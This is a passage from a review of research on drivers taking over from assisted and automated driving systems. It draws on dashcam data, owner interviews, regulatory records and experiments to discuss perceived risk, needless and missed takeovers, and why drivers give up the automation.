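Avoiding a collision takes only half as much deceleration. A steady relative deceleration of 5² / (2 × 20) = 0.625 m/s² would bring the closing speed to zero just as the gap ran out. At 1 m/s², the gap stops shrinking after five seconds, with 7.5 metres left. Although this braking is adequate, time to collision still falls from 4.0 to about 3.9 seconds during the first 1.1 seconds. If 4.0 was the lowest value before the takeover, this case is counted in the 78.5%, along with any near-collisions.

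Real drivers also need time to press the pedal. In takeovers that involved braking, average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off. Because this figure comes from an averaged curve, it does not measure reaction time. Still, at a closing speed of 5 m/s, a 20-metre gap can shrink by up to 6 metres in 1.2 seconds.

The 78.5% therefore mostly shows that people tend to take over while the gap is still becoming more dangerous. If time to collision has been falling steadily until the takeover, it will be lower immediately afterwards whatever the driver does. The size of the drop is more informative. Across all retained takeovers with a usable measurement, the median lowest time to collision was 12.8 seconds before the takeover and 8.7 seconds after it. Both are far above the 2.5 seconds that Wang and Zhou treat as a low margin.

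None of this shows that the takeover caused the danger, because a closing gap can both prompt a driver to take over and reduce time to collision. Whether the takeover helped depends on what the automation would have done. The takeover reduced the margin if the automation was about to brake harder than the driver did, but it may have prevented a crash if the automation had not detected the vehicle ahead. Clips of these two cases could look identical, and Wang and Zhou acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data what would have happened if the automation had stayed on.

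The researchers reviewed 749 takeovers they had selected for low margins, abrupt movements or strong driver reactions. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path, and in 82 another vehicle had suddenly cut in. In 97 of the rapid approaches, the vehicle visible in the video was missing from the recorded sensor data, appeared there late or did not match it. In one example, the manufacturer's system barely slowed for most of the approach, while two standard car-following models, given the same data, would have braked earlier. The driver seems to have had good reason to take over in that case. But these takeovers were hand-picked extremes, and a mismatch in the recorded data does not prove that the car's own controller missed the vehicle.

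Wang and Zhou estimate that half of the 2,031 conflicts ended within about 2.1 seconds and about three-quarters within five. They counted a conflict as over when time to collision returned to its earlier level or the gap stopped shrinking. These figures are estimates because the sensors lost the vehicle ahead in 772 cases. That vehicle may have turned off the road, which would have ended the danger, or the sensors may have stopped detecting it.

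### The case for continued braking support

Wang and Zhou argue that the car should keep assessing the danger in the seconds after the automation switches off, because pressing the brake pedal only begins the driver's response and the braking is still building up. Some cars already have dynamic brake support, which adds braking when the driver is not braking hard enough to avoid a crash.

This seems sensible, although the study did not test such a system. Most drivers would probably not need the help, since they braked harder when they were closing in faster (a rank correlation of 0.61), and their strongest braking generally exceeded what the gap and closing speed required. Extra braking would matter for the minority who respond too late or too gently.

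Identifying that minority takes more than watching for a falling time to collision, which would also flag the driver in the example who stops with 7.5 metres to spare. Wang and Zhou similarly point out that time to collision assumes that neither vehicle changes speed, even though the driver is braking. They suggest that the car should use the gap, the movement of the vehicle ahead and the braking already under way to predict how the approach will develop.

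### What drivers say they took over for

The clips contain no measure of fear or trust, and the video shows the road, not the driver's face. A fast approach may frighten one person and irritate another. The sample is also unusual. People who install openpilot or share its recordings probably know more about driver assistance than the average car owner. Five drivers accounted for 75 of the 308 disengagements in the analysis of excess looming, though the association was slightly stronger without them.

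For *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving and their Effect*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) lent cars to Porsche employees for a week of commuting in south-western Germany and had them record a voice note right after every intervention to explain why they took over. The 17 participants with usable data covered 4,334 km and intervened 3,335 times, or once every 1.7 minutes.

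The system was Level 1, meaning it controlled the car's speed while the driver steered. It used maps and cameras to follow speed limits and slow down for bends, and kept its distance from the vehicle ahead. It did not respond to red lights or give way to other traffic.

The researchers weighted the results so that each driver counted equally. Personal preference accounted for 53.7% of interventions, and traffic situations outside the system's abilities for 27.7%. Another 12.3% corrected wrong information, such as a misread speed limit or a vehicle the sensors had missed. Most of the rest were accidental or unexplained.

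On straight roads, about 85% of drivers' interventions raised the speed, usually to slightly above the limit. Only around 1% of all interventions concerned how the system followed the vehicle ahead, most often because drivers found it too sluggish in stop-and-go traffic. Some interventions responded to real hazards, such as vehicles the system had failed to detect, which accounted for about 3% of the total.

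These figures probably understate how often people felt at risk, because the categories did not include feeling unsafe. About a third of the speed changes at bends, turns and roundabouts were reductions, and a driver who braked because the car felt too fast for a bend would have been counted under personal preference. Schwager and colleagues also chose drivers who already knew the system and the route, and who were therefore less likely to be nervous than new users.

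Their "interventions" also include more than takeovers. In roughly a fifth, the driver changed the set speed with a lever, which leaves the automation engaged. The study is still a reason to interpret the American clips with caution. Wang and Zhou removed turns, lane changes and stops at lights, but their 6,206 takeovers could still include a driver who wanted to go 5 km/h faster on an open road.

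### Frequent takeovers and lower satisfaction

People who intervened more often were less satisfied with the German system. The rank correlation between satisfaction and interventions per minute was −0.60, which is strong for a study of this kind, and all 17 participants agreed that they would be happier if they had to intervene less. In the usual account, repeated takeovers eventually lead to disuse. These results suggest that they might do so by annoying people, even if nobody becomes afraid.

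The correlation does not show which came first. Someone who dislikes how a car drives will correct it more often, and may have disliked it from the first day. Schwager and colleagues asked about satisfaction only once, at the end of the week. They had also told participants to use the system as much as possible, so the study could not show whether dissatisfied drivers would have stopped using it.

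The researchers argue that some interventions matter more than others. Satisfaction correlated at −0.53 with the rate of interventions in situations the system was supposed to handle, but only at −0.32, which was not significant, with the rate in situations it was not designed for. Drivers may well forgive a car that fails to stop at a red light if they know it cannot detect one. But with 17 people, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance, so the article goes too far in calling the first correlation "much stronger".

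A change that satisfies one driver might annoy another. Six of the 17 drivers made more than 80% of the interventions meant to delay slowing down for a lower speed limit. If the manufacturer made every car slow down later, these six would intervene less, but some of the others might start intervening.

### Strategic, manoeuvre and control reasons

Earlier researchers had tried to work out drivers' reasons from recordings alone. According to Schwager and colleagues, Gershon and colleagues (2021) analysed 428 disengagements by 14 drivers of cars with Super Cruise, General Motors' Level 2 system. They sorted the driver-initiated ones using a scheme from driving psychology that divides driving into three levels: strategic decisions about the trip, such as leaving the motorway to reach a destination; manoeuvre decisions in traffic, such as overtaking a lorry; and moment-to-moment control of the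 car, such as correcting its position in the lane.

Perceived risk could contribute to takeovers at any of these levels, but it is the obvious explanation mainly for control takeovers. A driver who takes over to leave the motorway at the planned exit would have done so however safe the car felt. Wang and Zhou's filter makes a similar distinction by removing most strategic and manoeuvre takeovers.

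Yang and colleagues (2023) used a computer to sort 739 takeovers by 16 drivers of cars with Super Cruise or Tesla's Autopilot. It found four clusters: normal, braking, accelerating and evasive. The name "evasive" describes what the car did, though it sounds closest to fear. As Schwager and colleagues point out, none of these recordings includes the driver's own explanation. Video of someone braking behind a lorry cannot show whether they thought the car had failed to detect it. Interviews with owners are better suited to that question.

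### California's disengagement counts

The best-known public record of takeovers came from test fleets in California. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing vehicles at Level 3 or above to report every year how often the automation disengaged. The last of the DMV's annual releases, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), covers more than 9 million test miles.

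Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, found that test drivers took over more often in months when the automation switched itself off more often per mile, with a correlation of 0.73. They attributed this mainly to drivers losing trust after seeing the system fail.

There are simpler explanations for the strong correlation between the two kinds of disengagement than a change in drivers' trust. Difficult roads could cause both kinds. The correlation could also come from pooling data from two very different companies. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz had reported the two kinds separately, and Google's cars disengaged 1.1 times per 1,000 miles while Mercedes-Benz's disengaged 980 times.

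Test drivers also don't represent ordinary drivers well. The companies trained them and told them to take over as often as they felt necessary, including for a more comfortable ride. Google, however, reported a driver's takeover only if safety had required it, and counted 69. It simulated what would have happened if the driver had not stepped in, and found that 13 of the 69 would have ended in a collision. Wang and Zhou lack this kind of evidence about needless takeovers, but the simulations don't show how the drivers felt.

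California's DMV adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026 that no longer require companies to file disengagement reports, as confirmed in a hearing paper, the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV accepts the industry's argument that many disengagements are discretionary or routine and do not indicate a failure of the automation.

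The current rule, in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, requires companies testing with a driver on board to file monthly reports of every takeover made in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that prevents the automation from driving reliably. This requirement began 120 days after the regulations took effect. Companies must also report hard braking by the automation on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph.

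The new reports should be a better guide to how reliable the vehicles are, but they will be even less useful for studying fear because they no longer include cases where a test driver takes over from a working system out of nervousness.

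## Interviews with owners: from single takeovers to giving up the system

Owners can say why they took over and whether they used the automation again the next day. In two interview studies, they described many frightening moments, but also many takeovers unrelated to danger. A few had left the automation off for weeks, far longer than any of the simulator experiments lasted.

### Driver, automation and other people

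Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, analysed interviews with 103 Tesla users. All had Autopilot, a Level 2 system meant mainly for motorways. Most (82%) also used Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a test version of a Level 2 system that also drives on ordinary streets. The researchers asked whether and why they disengaged each system, and when the systems disengaged on their own.

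The researchers arranged the owners' answers into a "triadic" model of the driver, the automation and other people. Drivers take over when they expect the car to fail or when they dislike what it is doing. The automation switches itself off when the car's sensors detect signs of inattention, or when the driver goes too fast. Drivers also imagine how passengers and other road users feel about the car's behaviour, and may take over for their sake.

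Unintended disengagements complicate any count of takeovers. Several owners had accidentally switched the automation off while turning the wheel to show that their hands were on it, and one got a warning because of sunglasses. After some violations, the car would not let the owner turn the automation back on until they had parked. A usage log would show these people driving manually, although they had not chosen to.

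The model covers many possible causes of disengagement, but not how common or how strong each one is. Nordhoff and De Winter kept every reason that came up at least five times and did not rank them.

### Takeovers out of felt danger

Some of the dangers owners described were real. One owner stopped at a rural level crossing while a train was passing and switched on FSD Beta. The display showed the train as a line of lorries, then showed nothing, and the car began to accelerate towards the train. Other owners described the car swerving towards a vehicle alongside, or edging into oncoming traffic while waiting to turn left. In one case the steering wheel jerked hard enough to pull the owner's arm off the armrest, and the dashcam video showed no reason for it.

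In other cases the driver took over before anything went wrong. Nordhoff and De Winter call this anticipated failure and point out that some of these takeovers may have been unnecessary. They group discomfort, a low feeling of safety and lack of trust into one category of reasons for these takeovers, so we cannot tell from it whether perceived risk prompted a takeover directly or by lowering trust.

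Two owners said they often braked because the car slowed down late behind other vehicles. One did not trust FSD Beta to stop in time and attributed 90% of their disengagements to braking. The other was "pretty sure it would stop" but still braked first about 80% of the time, because waiting to find out felt unsafe. For the second owner, perceived risk led to takeovers without much loss of trust. Both owners were explaining their behavior afterwards, though, and drivers may not know exactly why they braked.

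### Annoyance, embarrassment and other reasons

One owner said they avoided FSD Beta because they found it annoying to "babysit the car" and preferred to drive, and that safety had nothing to do with it. Others switched it off when they were tired, because supervising it took more effort than driving. This does not fit well with Jeevanandam and Jain's model, in which high workload is a reason to leave the automation on. Their rule may suit a system that reduces the driver's workload, but for these owners FSD Beta increased it.

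Embarrassment was another common theme. One driver took over near a woman walking a dog, expecting the car to miss them both but make a foolish-looking turn. Another said they disengaged mostly out of courtesy, because other drivers might think a car creeping forward at a junction was about to pull out. Passengers also influenced whether drivers used the system. One man's wife told him to go and get the divorce papers if he used FSD Beta with her in the car again.

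Owners' remaining reasons for taking over were more mundane: the car had chosen the wrong route, they were in a hurry, or they wanted to enjoy a mountain road. One owner blamed navigation for most of their disengagements in a particular software version.

Owners sometimes feel danger and social discomfort together. One owner, with another car close behind, worried that FSD Beta would brake for no reason and cause a crash, and also that it would anger the other driver. Asking this owner to choose between fear and embarrassment would give a misleading answer.

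### Nine themes from 35 drivers

For *Disuse of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS)*, Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2025) interviewed 18 women and 17 men in the United States, aged 24 to 62, whom they found through a recruitment agency. All the participants had used adaptive cruise control and lane keeping together for more than six months. They were more varied than Tesla enthusiasts testing unfinished software, who are an unusual group. The researchers identified nine themes in three categories.

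| Group | Theme | Example of a reason for driving manually |
|---|---|---|
| Driving task | Strategic | The car takes the quickest route instead of the one past the woods |
| Driving task | Tactical | Cruise control needs restarting after every stop sign |
| Driving task | Operational | The car takes a curved slip road too fast, or waits too long at a junction |
| Human | Sense of control | The driver enjoys driving or sees no need for help |
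| Human | Knowledge | The driver does not know how far ahead the car can see |
| Human | Trust | The driver doubts that the car would detect a child running out |
| Human | Responsibility | The driver would be to blame for the car's mistake |
| Environment | Road users | Cyclists appear suddenly in city traffic |
| Environment | Road situation | The car follows painted lines instead of traffic cones |

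Many of these reasons, including embarrassment, match those of the Tesla enthusiasts. One driver said they turned the system off less for safety than because they didn't want other motorists to think "I'm driving that way".

Both groups also included people who preferred to drive manually in unfamiliar places. This seems to be the opposite of the finding in a navigation-aid study that Lee and See describe, where errors reduced reliance more among drivers who knew the city. The difference may arise because someone who knows the streets can easily do without directions, while a Level 2 driver has to judge whether the car is about to make a mistake, which is easier on a familiar road. One driver used full self-driving on known routes because they knew what the car should be doing, and turned it off partway through trips to new destinations.

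### Can takeovers add up to disuse?

Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios argue that single disengagements may accumulate and, if nobody deals with their causes, lead drivers to give up the system completely. They therefore use "disuse" for both occasional disengagement and lasting avoidance. But they took this accumulation as a premise and did not test it. They asked drivers whether they used the system all the time, when they preferred to drive manually, and what they did in places such as school zones. They list no question about how a driver's use had changed over the months.

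Their broad definition of disuse also covers switching the system off both when it works badly and when it works well, and the difference matters for safety. A driver whose car tries to follow the old lane markings through roadworks is right to switch the system off there. If the same driver never used it again on an open motorway where it worked well, that would be disuse in the stricter sense.

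The best example in these interviews of takeovers adding up involves effort instead of fear. Drivers in cities had to brake for a light or a stop sign, restart adaptive cruise control and brake again a block later. Each takeover was trivial, but together they made the system more work than driving without it, so the drivers stopped using it in town. This fits the Porsche employees' dissatisfaction with frequent interventions, and here the drivers were free to stop using the system.

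Fear can also restrict use without ending it. A driver in New York was so worried about cyclists that they used the automation only on motorways. This lasting restriction may be sensible if the system copes badly with cyclists.

The Tesla interviews give mixed evidence on whether repeated takeovers lead owners to give up the system. The owner who did not want to babysit the car also doubted that FSD Beta could run for ten minutes without a disengagement, so frequent takeovers may have contributed to their preference for driving themselves. Another owner said the car had gone at most about a kilometre "so far" before they had to do something, which suggests that they were still trying it. Some owners tested each new version on the same roads, and finding failures was part of the purpose of those drives.

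### Trusting the car but feeling responsible

Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios argue that people who trust the automation also sometimes switch it off, because they would feel responsible for whatever it did. Several participants expected to take the legal blame if the software caused a crash, but some said they would still want control even if they were not legally responsible. One said they could hardly imagine the weight on their conscience if the car struck a child while their hands were busy with something else.

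To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a driver thinks they would hit a pedestrian once in a million trips past a school, and that the car would do so once in two million. They also feel that such a crash would be three times as hard to live with if the car was driving. Per million trips, the expected burden is 1 × 1 = 1 when they drive and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 when the car does. So they drive, although they believe the car is twice as safe. Further evidence of the car's safety would change their mind only if it convinced them that the car was more than three times as safe as they are.

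If this is common, designers cannot prevent every needless takeover by making trust more accurate. It would also help explain why people take over around pedestrians in particular. One participant said that hitting a person is different from hitting a car. In the Delft simulator, a crossing pedestrian made the same dynamic driving much less comfortable.

The interviews offer only modest support for the idea that drivers who trust the car still take over because they feel responsible. The driver who came closest to describing this said the car would see more than they could, but if something happened it would still be their fault. The same driver also described the car starting to drive into a construction area, and said it needed to read situations better. Their trust was far from complete, so both doubt and responsibility may have led them to take over.

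### Sudden unexplained braking

Sudden braking with nothing ahead, often called phantom braking, is the best-documented frightening event that led people to stop using the automation. One of the Tesla owners was on a motorway in perfect weather when the car slowed almost instantly from 80 mph to about 40, and a car behind nearly hit it. The owner did not use the system for "the next month or so".

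Other owners stopped for different lengths of time, and not always out of fear:

| What happened | What the owner did |
|---|---|
| The car took a motorway exit it should not have taken | Drove manually for the rest of the 30-minute trip |
| A new software version repeatedly did something bad on one stretch of road | Did not use that version, but tried the next one |
| The car braked from 80 mph to about 40 | Stopped for about a month |
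| The car often braked at random on motorways | Stopped for a while, except when nobody was near |
| Several updates brought no improvement | Stopped for a while out of frustration |

These breaks last much longer than trust took to recover in the Austrian experiment, where the drive continued and the automation worked properly again. An owner who leaves the automation off stays in Lee and See's closed loop, but new software can give Tesla owners a reason to try again. Several said they would avoid a bad release and come back for the next one.

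Whether drivers can predict a fault probably matters too. One owner knew of a motorway bend where the map data were wrong, so they switched Autopilot off before the bend and on again after it. Drivers can't do this when a fault might occur anywhere. This agrees with the older finding that small unpredictable faults damage trust more than large constant ones.

In February 2022, the US regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected braking in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y after receiving 354 complaints in nine months (NHTSA, *Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022). Owners said the cars braked without warning, often several times in one drive. NHTSA had 758 reports by May, when it wrote to Tesla for information (NHTSA, 2022).

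The agency closed the case in June 2026. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists 1,182 reports to the agency and 25,731 to Tesla. Without duplicates, that is about 25,900 reports for 695,000 cars, or 3.7 per 100 cars, though an owner could report more than once and many probably never reported. Typically, the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, and the driver overrode the braking with the accelerator. NHTSA identified no collisions.

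An event can be alarming and still rarely cause a crash. Suppose a car at 110 km/h slows by 15 mph (6.7 m/s) over two seconds, and the driver behind does not react. The gap between them shrinks by 6.7 metres. If the gap was 45 metres, it is now about 38, and time to collision is 5.7 seconds. If it was only 15 metres, it is now about 8, and time to collision is 1.2 seconds. This is presumably why the owner in the table still used the system when nobody was near.

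The owner whose car slowed by 40 mph had a much worse experience than the typical complainant. They described the slowdown as automatic emergency braking, which NHTSA treats as a separate function, so it may not have been the fault that others reported. A driver who stops using the system for a month after such a scare is not obviously making a mistake, because they cannot know whether it will happen again.

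Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the braking. Complaints later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates probably helped, but complaints are a poor measure of how often the cars braked. NHTSA found that complaints rose around recalls and news coverage, and owners who had stopped using the system would have had no new braking to report. The agency closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said this did not rule out a safety defect. Its record does not cover how many owners stopped using the automation.

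### Heavy use in 2026

Press reports from 2026 describe owners who rely on the automation much more than the early testers did. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) describes a full-time Uber driver in San Francisco who uses it on city streets, in traffic and past roadworks. The 95% is his own estimate of how often he relies on the system, so it doesn't show how much Tesla owners in general use it. The article also mentions the president of two Tesla owners' clubs, who has used versions of the system since 2020. He evidently kept using it during the years when complaints about sudden braking were common, but one would expect an owners' club president to be among the least likely to give up.

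Older drivers are another group with a strong reason to keep using the automation. Rose (2026), in *Seniors embrace Tesla automated driving technology despite questions about safety*, reports that some use Tesla's system to stay on the road longer, while safety experts warn that the company may be overselling it. Someone who would otherwise have to stop driving may be willing to put up with a few frights. The experts' warning is about owners trusting the car too much, which is the opposite problem from disuse.

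These stories do not contradict the interviews. The owners in 2023 were describing early test software, and the car's behaviour has since changed. A driver can also use the automation on nearly every trip and still take over several times on each.

Surveys of the general public also show growing acceptance of Level 2. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* draws on nationally representative samples of about 1,800 to 2,200 people a year. Over the period, drivers' trust in Level 2 rose and all their concerns about it declined, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. In 2025, 47.2% of drivers were still very or extremely concerned about a Level 2 system malfunctioning, compared with 80.6% for Level 5.

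Rising public trust does not mean that fewer owners are giving up the system. The foundation surveyed licensed drivers with some understanding of automation, whether or not they had used it. It also measured trust by asking whether the technology would make a crash less likely, and an owner can believe that while finding their own car's braking unbearable.

The survey reached 316 drivers twice, once in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. Of the 76 who first said they would be most comfortable owning a Level 2 car, 40 gave the same answer again, 21 chose a higher level and 15 chose a lower one. Many who started at the extremes moved towards the middle, but some of that movement is unavoidable because a person who first chose Level 5 can only stay or move down. These answers are about cars that people would like to own, so a change from Level 2 to Level 0 does not show that a driver stopped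 using the automation.

### Following drivers from a first fright

Neither the interviews, the complaints nor the survey followed the same drivers from a first fright to giving up the automation. Nordhoff and De Winter's interview included questions about stopping use of the automation for prolonged periods and about how feeling unsafe affected later drives, but their article analyses only the two questions on disengagement.

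Recruitment is a bigger obstacle. People who have given up a system are unlikely to spend time in its online communities, where the Tesla researchers recruited their participants. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios required more than six months of experience, which excludes anyone who quit early after a frightening experience. Interviews with people who kept using a system can show why they take over and why they sometimes stop for a while, but will underrepresent those who stopped for good.

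A better study would begin when people get the car and record when they switch the automation on, along with brief ratings of perceived risk and trust. After a sudden braking event, researchers could compare the driver's use over the following weeks with that of similar drivers who had not experienced one. The study would need to run through at least one software update, because an owner who seems to have given up the system for good may try the new version.

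## Rural J-turns and automated swerves: needless takeovers and missed ones

Owners can explain why they took over, but usually nobody knows what the car would have done next. In an experiment, researchers can decide in advance what the car will do, so they know whether a takeover was needless or a driver who did nothing made a mistake.

### Stated takeovers at a J-turn

To cross a rural dual carriageway from a minor road, drivers normally have to cross fast traffic from both directions. At a J-turn they turn right instead, make a U-turn further along and come back. This adds about a minute to the trip but greatly reduces serious crashes. Morris, Schwieters and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Driver Takeover Decisions and Trust of AVs at Rural Intersections*, asked whether this unusual manoeuvre makes people less willing to let a Level 3 car keep driving.

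The University of Minnesota researchers surveyed 271 drivers online. Each watched five short driving-simulator videos of an ordinary junction, two J-turns, a roundabout and roadworks, either all with traffic or all without. A researcher in dark clothes and gloves drove the simulator, mostly out of shot, so that the car seemed to drive itself. After each video, participants said whether they would have preferred to take over. They had no controls, so the study measured stated preferences rather than actual takeovers.

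| Would have taken over | With traffic | Without traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary junction | 63% | 57% |
| J-turns and roundabout | 61% | 59% |
| Roadworks | 57% | 62% |

None of the differences between junctions was significant. Morris and colleagues combined the J-turns with the roundabout, so their comparison cannot isolate the effect of J-turns, though a large effect would probably still have appeared.

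Participants who wanted to take over trusted the car 1.7 points less on a seven-point scale. But they answered the takeover question first and may have chosen a trust rating to match. A longer trust questionnaire had the same problem, and its total also partly measures perceived risk because one of its six statements was "This driving scenario was risky".

The university's Center for Transportation Studies (CTS) reported that the study showed attitudes matter far more than junction design. The study's statistical models predict trust and comfort, not takeover, although CTS's *Trust vs. takeover* lists experience with driver assistance, education, location and approval of J-turns as predictors of takeover. Drivers were slightly more comfortable with the idea of a Level 3 car at a J-turn if their own car had more assistance features (0.11 points per feature on a five-point scale) or if they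 thought J-turns were a good idea (0.17 points for each point of agreement). These effects may well extend to takeovers, since people who wanted to take over were also much less comfortable, but the researchers did not test this.

The car in the videos got through the junctions, so taking over would presumably have been needless. Morris and colleagues worry that a driver who takes over might choose a more dangerous gap than the automation would. But survey respondents can say they would take over without having to choose a gap, so the 60% figure may be far too high for real driving.

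### A box in the road

Far fewer people took over in a real car. In *Do you trust me?*, Britten, Johns and colleagues (2023) tested 36 people aged 30 to 75 in a Ford Edge that an experimenter steered from the back seat. Participants knew the experimenter had controls, which the researchers described as a backup and an aid to the automation.

Participants first spent about two hours on public roads in Virginia, switching between manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3. The car then followed another vehicle along a test track at 45 mph. About 78 metres before a cardboard box, the vehicle ahead swerved or braked, revealing the box. The test car steered around the box when the other vehicle braked, and stopped about 9 metres short of it when the other vehicle swerved. The researchers aimed for a force of about 0.3 g, which is firm but well short of an emergency manoeuvre.

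Of the 34 people with usable video, 11 reached for the steering wheel and only two took over, one during a swerve and one during braking. Both took over safely. With so few people, the true takeover rate could be from about 1% to 20%.

People took over more often in a simulator study by Becker, Brandenburg and Thüring (2022), in *Driver-initiated take-overs during critical braking maneuvers in automated driving*. According to Britten and colleagues, between 15.7% and 25.5% intervened while the car braked for a vehicle cutting in, and some of these interventions led to collisions. The danger was much greater there, with a time headway of at most 0.31 seconds. In Virginia, the box was almost four seconds away when the manoeuvre was due to start. (Britten and colleagues also give a figure of 1.5 seconds, but that is only 30 metres at 45 mph, too short for the car to stop with the braking they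 recorded.)

Interrupting an automated swerve could be worse than interrupting gentle braking. In a simulator study by Roche, Becker and Thüring (2022), 60 people took over during a critical lane change and tended to leave the lane or hit an obstacle. They had to take over, so the experiment shows how such takeovers can go wrong, but not how often people would choose to make them.

Britten and colleagues did not measure trust, but inferred from behaviour that most of their participants trusted the car enough not to intervene. Twelve of the 34 were looking away from the road just before the manoeuvre, and others may have relied on the experimenter behind them. Some may have been slow to react, since the two who took over did not brake until 2.3 and 3.0 seconds after the car began to move. If the car had done nothing about the box, the same inaction would have looked like a failure to respond.

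### A ransom demand on the screen

A driver may also take over because of a fault that does not affect the driving. In *Under pressure*, Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023) recruited 38 people for a simulator study of Level 3 driving. Participants did a word search on paper while the car drove. In one drive, the turn signals failed to appear on the displays as the car overtook another vehicle. In another, a ransomware message addressed the participant by name and demanded £200 in Bitcoin. The car overtook properly both times and never issued a takeover request.

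Nine of the 33 people with usable data took over after the ransom demand, compared with six of 32 after the silent failure. The abstract reports this as a difference, but it was not statistically significant. The stronger result is that 24 people resumed the word search after the ransom demand, compared with 32 after the silent failure.

Only one of the six participants who took over after the silent failure had noticed the missing signals. Payre and colleagues suggest that the others were reacting to the overtaking itself. Yet nobody took over in a third drive, which had the same manoeuvre but no fault, so these takeovers are hard to explain.

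Payre and colleagues also say that "objective trust" fell, meaning that people took over or stopped doing the word search. But participants' own ratings of their trust did not differ significantly between the three drives. Those who took over rated their trust lower than those who did not, but everyone rated their trust after the drive, when they knew what they had done.

All of these takeovers were needless, because the car was driving adequately. But they were not necessarily unreasonable, since a driver who sees that criminals have broken into the car's computer cannot know that the steering is unaffected. Taking over also had risks. Steering was more variable among those who took over, and one driver crashed about four seconds after the message appeared.

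### Waiting for a car that will not brake

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) tested drivers whose car was going to hit something unless they intervened. Seventy-six people supervised an automated Volvo for half an hour on a Swedish test track, following another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. The vehicle ahead then changed lane, revealing a stationary balloon car or a rubbish bag about 60 metres away. The automation neither braked nor gave a warning. The researchers had told participants beforehand that the automation had limitations, including in handling objects in the lane, and that they should intervene when necessary.

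Twenty-one of the 76 drivers hit the object. Nearly everyone was looking at the road in the last two seconds, so distraction at that moment did not cause most of the crashes. Of the drivers who crashed, about a third never put their hands on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked.

After the event, participants rated how much they had trusted the automation to handle the situation. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 who reported high trust. Of the rest, 26 reported low trust and four fell in between.

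| Typical time before reaching the object | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of surprise | 7.6 s | 7.3 s |
| Hands on the wheel, if not already there | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |
| Start of steering | 1.1 s | 1.9 s |

People reacted so early because the object was briefly visible from the top of a rise before the vehicle ahead hid it again. High-trust drivers showed surprise at about the same time as the others but steered 0.8 seconds later, after the car had travelled another 16 metres. By then looming had reached about 0.9 per second, compared with about 0.5 when low-trust drivers steered. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that high-trust drivers tolerated more looming because they expected the car to act.

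People who had just crashed may have reported high trust to explain why they did nothing, though the early surprise reactions make this less likely to account for the whole result.

Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not help. Nine of the 30 drivers with this requirement crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 without it, and both groups began steering at about the same time. Many drivers with their hands on the wheel were still waiting for the car to act. This counts against slow readiness as the cause of their hesitation, leaving weak evidence and a high decision boundary as the other possible causes.

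### Knowing the limits and over-trusting anyway

Some owners recognise this problem in themselves. In *I will raise my hand and say ‘I over-trust Autopilot’*, Nordhoff and Hagenzieker (2024) analysed what the 103 Tesla owners interviewed for the disengagement study said about trust and safety. In all, 93% trusted Autopilot, but only 42% trusted FSD Beta. The owner quoted in the title admitted to using Autopilot "too liberally".

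Most owners understood that they had to supervise the car, and 79% correctly said that Autopilot did not make driving autonomous. But some still took their hands off the wheel or stopped watching the road. One felt safe enough to look away for "a couple minutes". Another had written a whole email while driving a Model X but could not do so in a Model 3, because its cabin camera checked whether the driver was paying attention.

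The interviews cannot show how often such habits lead to missed takeovers, but they suggest that teaching people the automation's limits is not enough. This fits the Swedish experiment, where many people crashed despite being told about those limits. A camera that detects inattention might help the owner writing emails, but not a driver who is watching the road and expects the car to brake.

### Choosing when to intervene

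The swerve experiment and the Swedish experiment supply the two halves of a table of possible outcomes:

| | Driver takes over in time | Driver does not |
|---|---|---|
| Automation would have coped | Needless takeover (2 of 34) | Correct reliance (32 of 34) |
| Automation would have failed | Necessary takeover (55 of 76) | Missed takeover (21 of 76) |

Combining the rows into an overall error rate would be misleading, because the researchers decided that the automation would always cope in one experiment and always fail in the other. On the road, failures are much rarer than situations the automation handles, and needless takeovers have very different consequences from missed ones.

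Suppose a driver decides whether to take over by how alarming a situation feels. In this invented example, the driver feels at least slight alarm in 99% of situations where the automation will fail and 40% of those where it will cope. For at least moderate alarm, the figures are 90% and 10%, and for strong alarm they are 60% and 1%. A driver who takes over at slight alarm therefore misses almost no failures but makes many needless takeovers. One who waits for strong alarm makes very few needless takeovers but misses 40% of failures.

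The next table gives the total cost of errors over 10,000 situations. Costs are in arbitrary units, and correct decisions cost nothing.

| Failure rate | Cost of a missed takeover | Cost of a needless one | Total: slight alarm | Total: moderate alarm | Total: strong alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 | 4,060 | **1,990** | 4,099 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 4,006 | 1,099 | **500** |
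| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 1 | **4,960** | 10,990 | 40,099 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 10 | 39,700 | 10,900 | **4,990** |

In the first row, a driver who takes over at moderate alarm misses 10 of the 100 failures, at a cost of 1,000. The driver also takes over needlessly in 990 of the 9,900 other situations, at a cost of 990.

If the automation fails less often, the driver should wait for a stronger sign. The same is true if a needless takeover is more harmful, as it might be in the middle of a swerve. If a missed takeover is more harmful, the driver should act sooner. The general rule is to take over when

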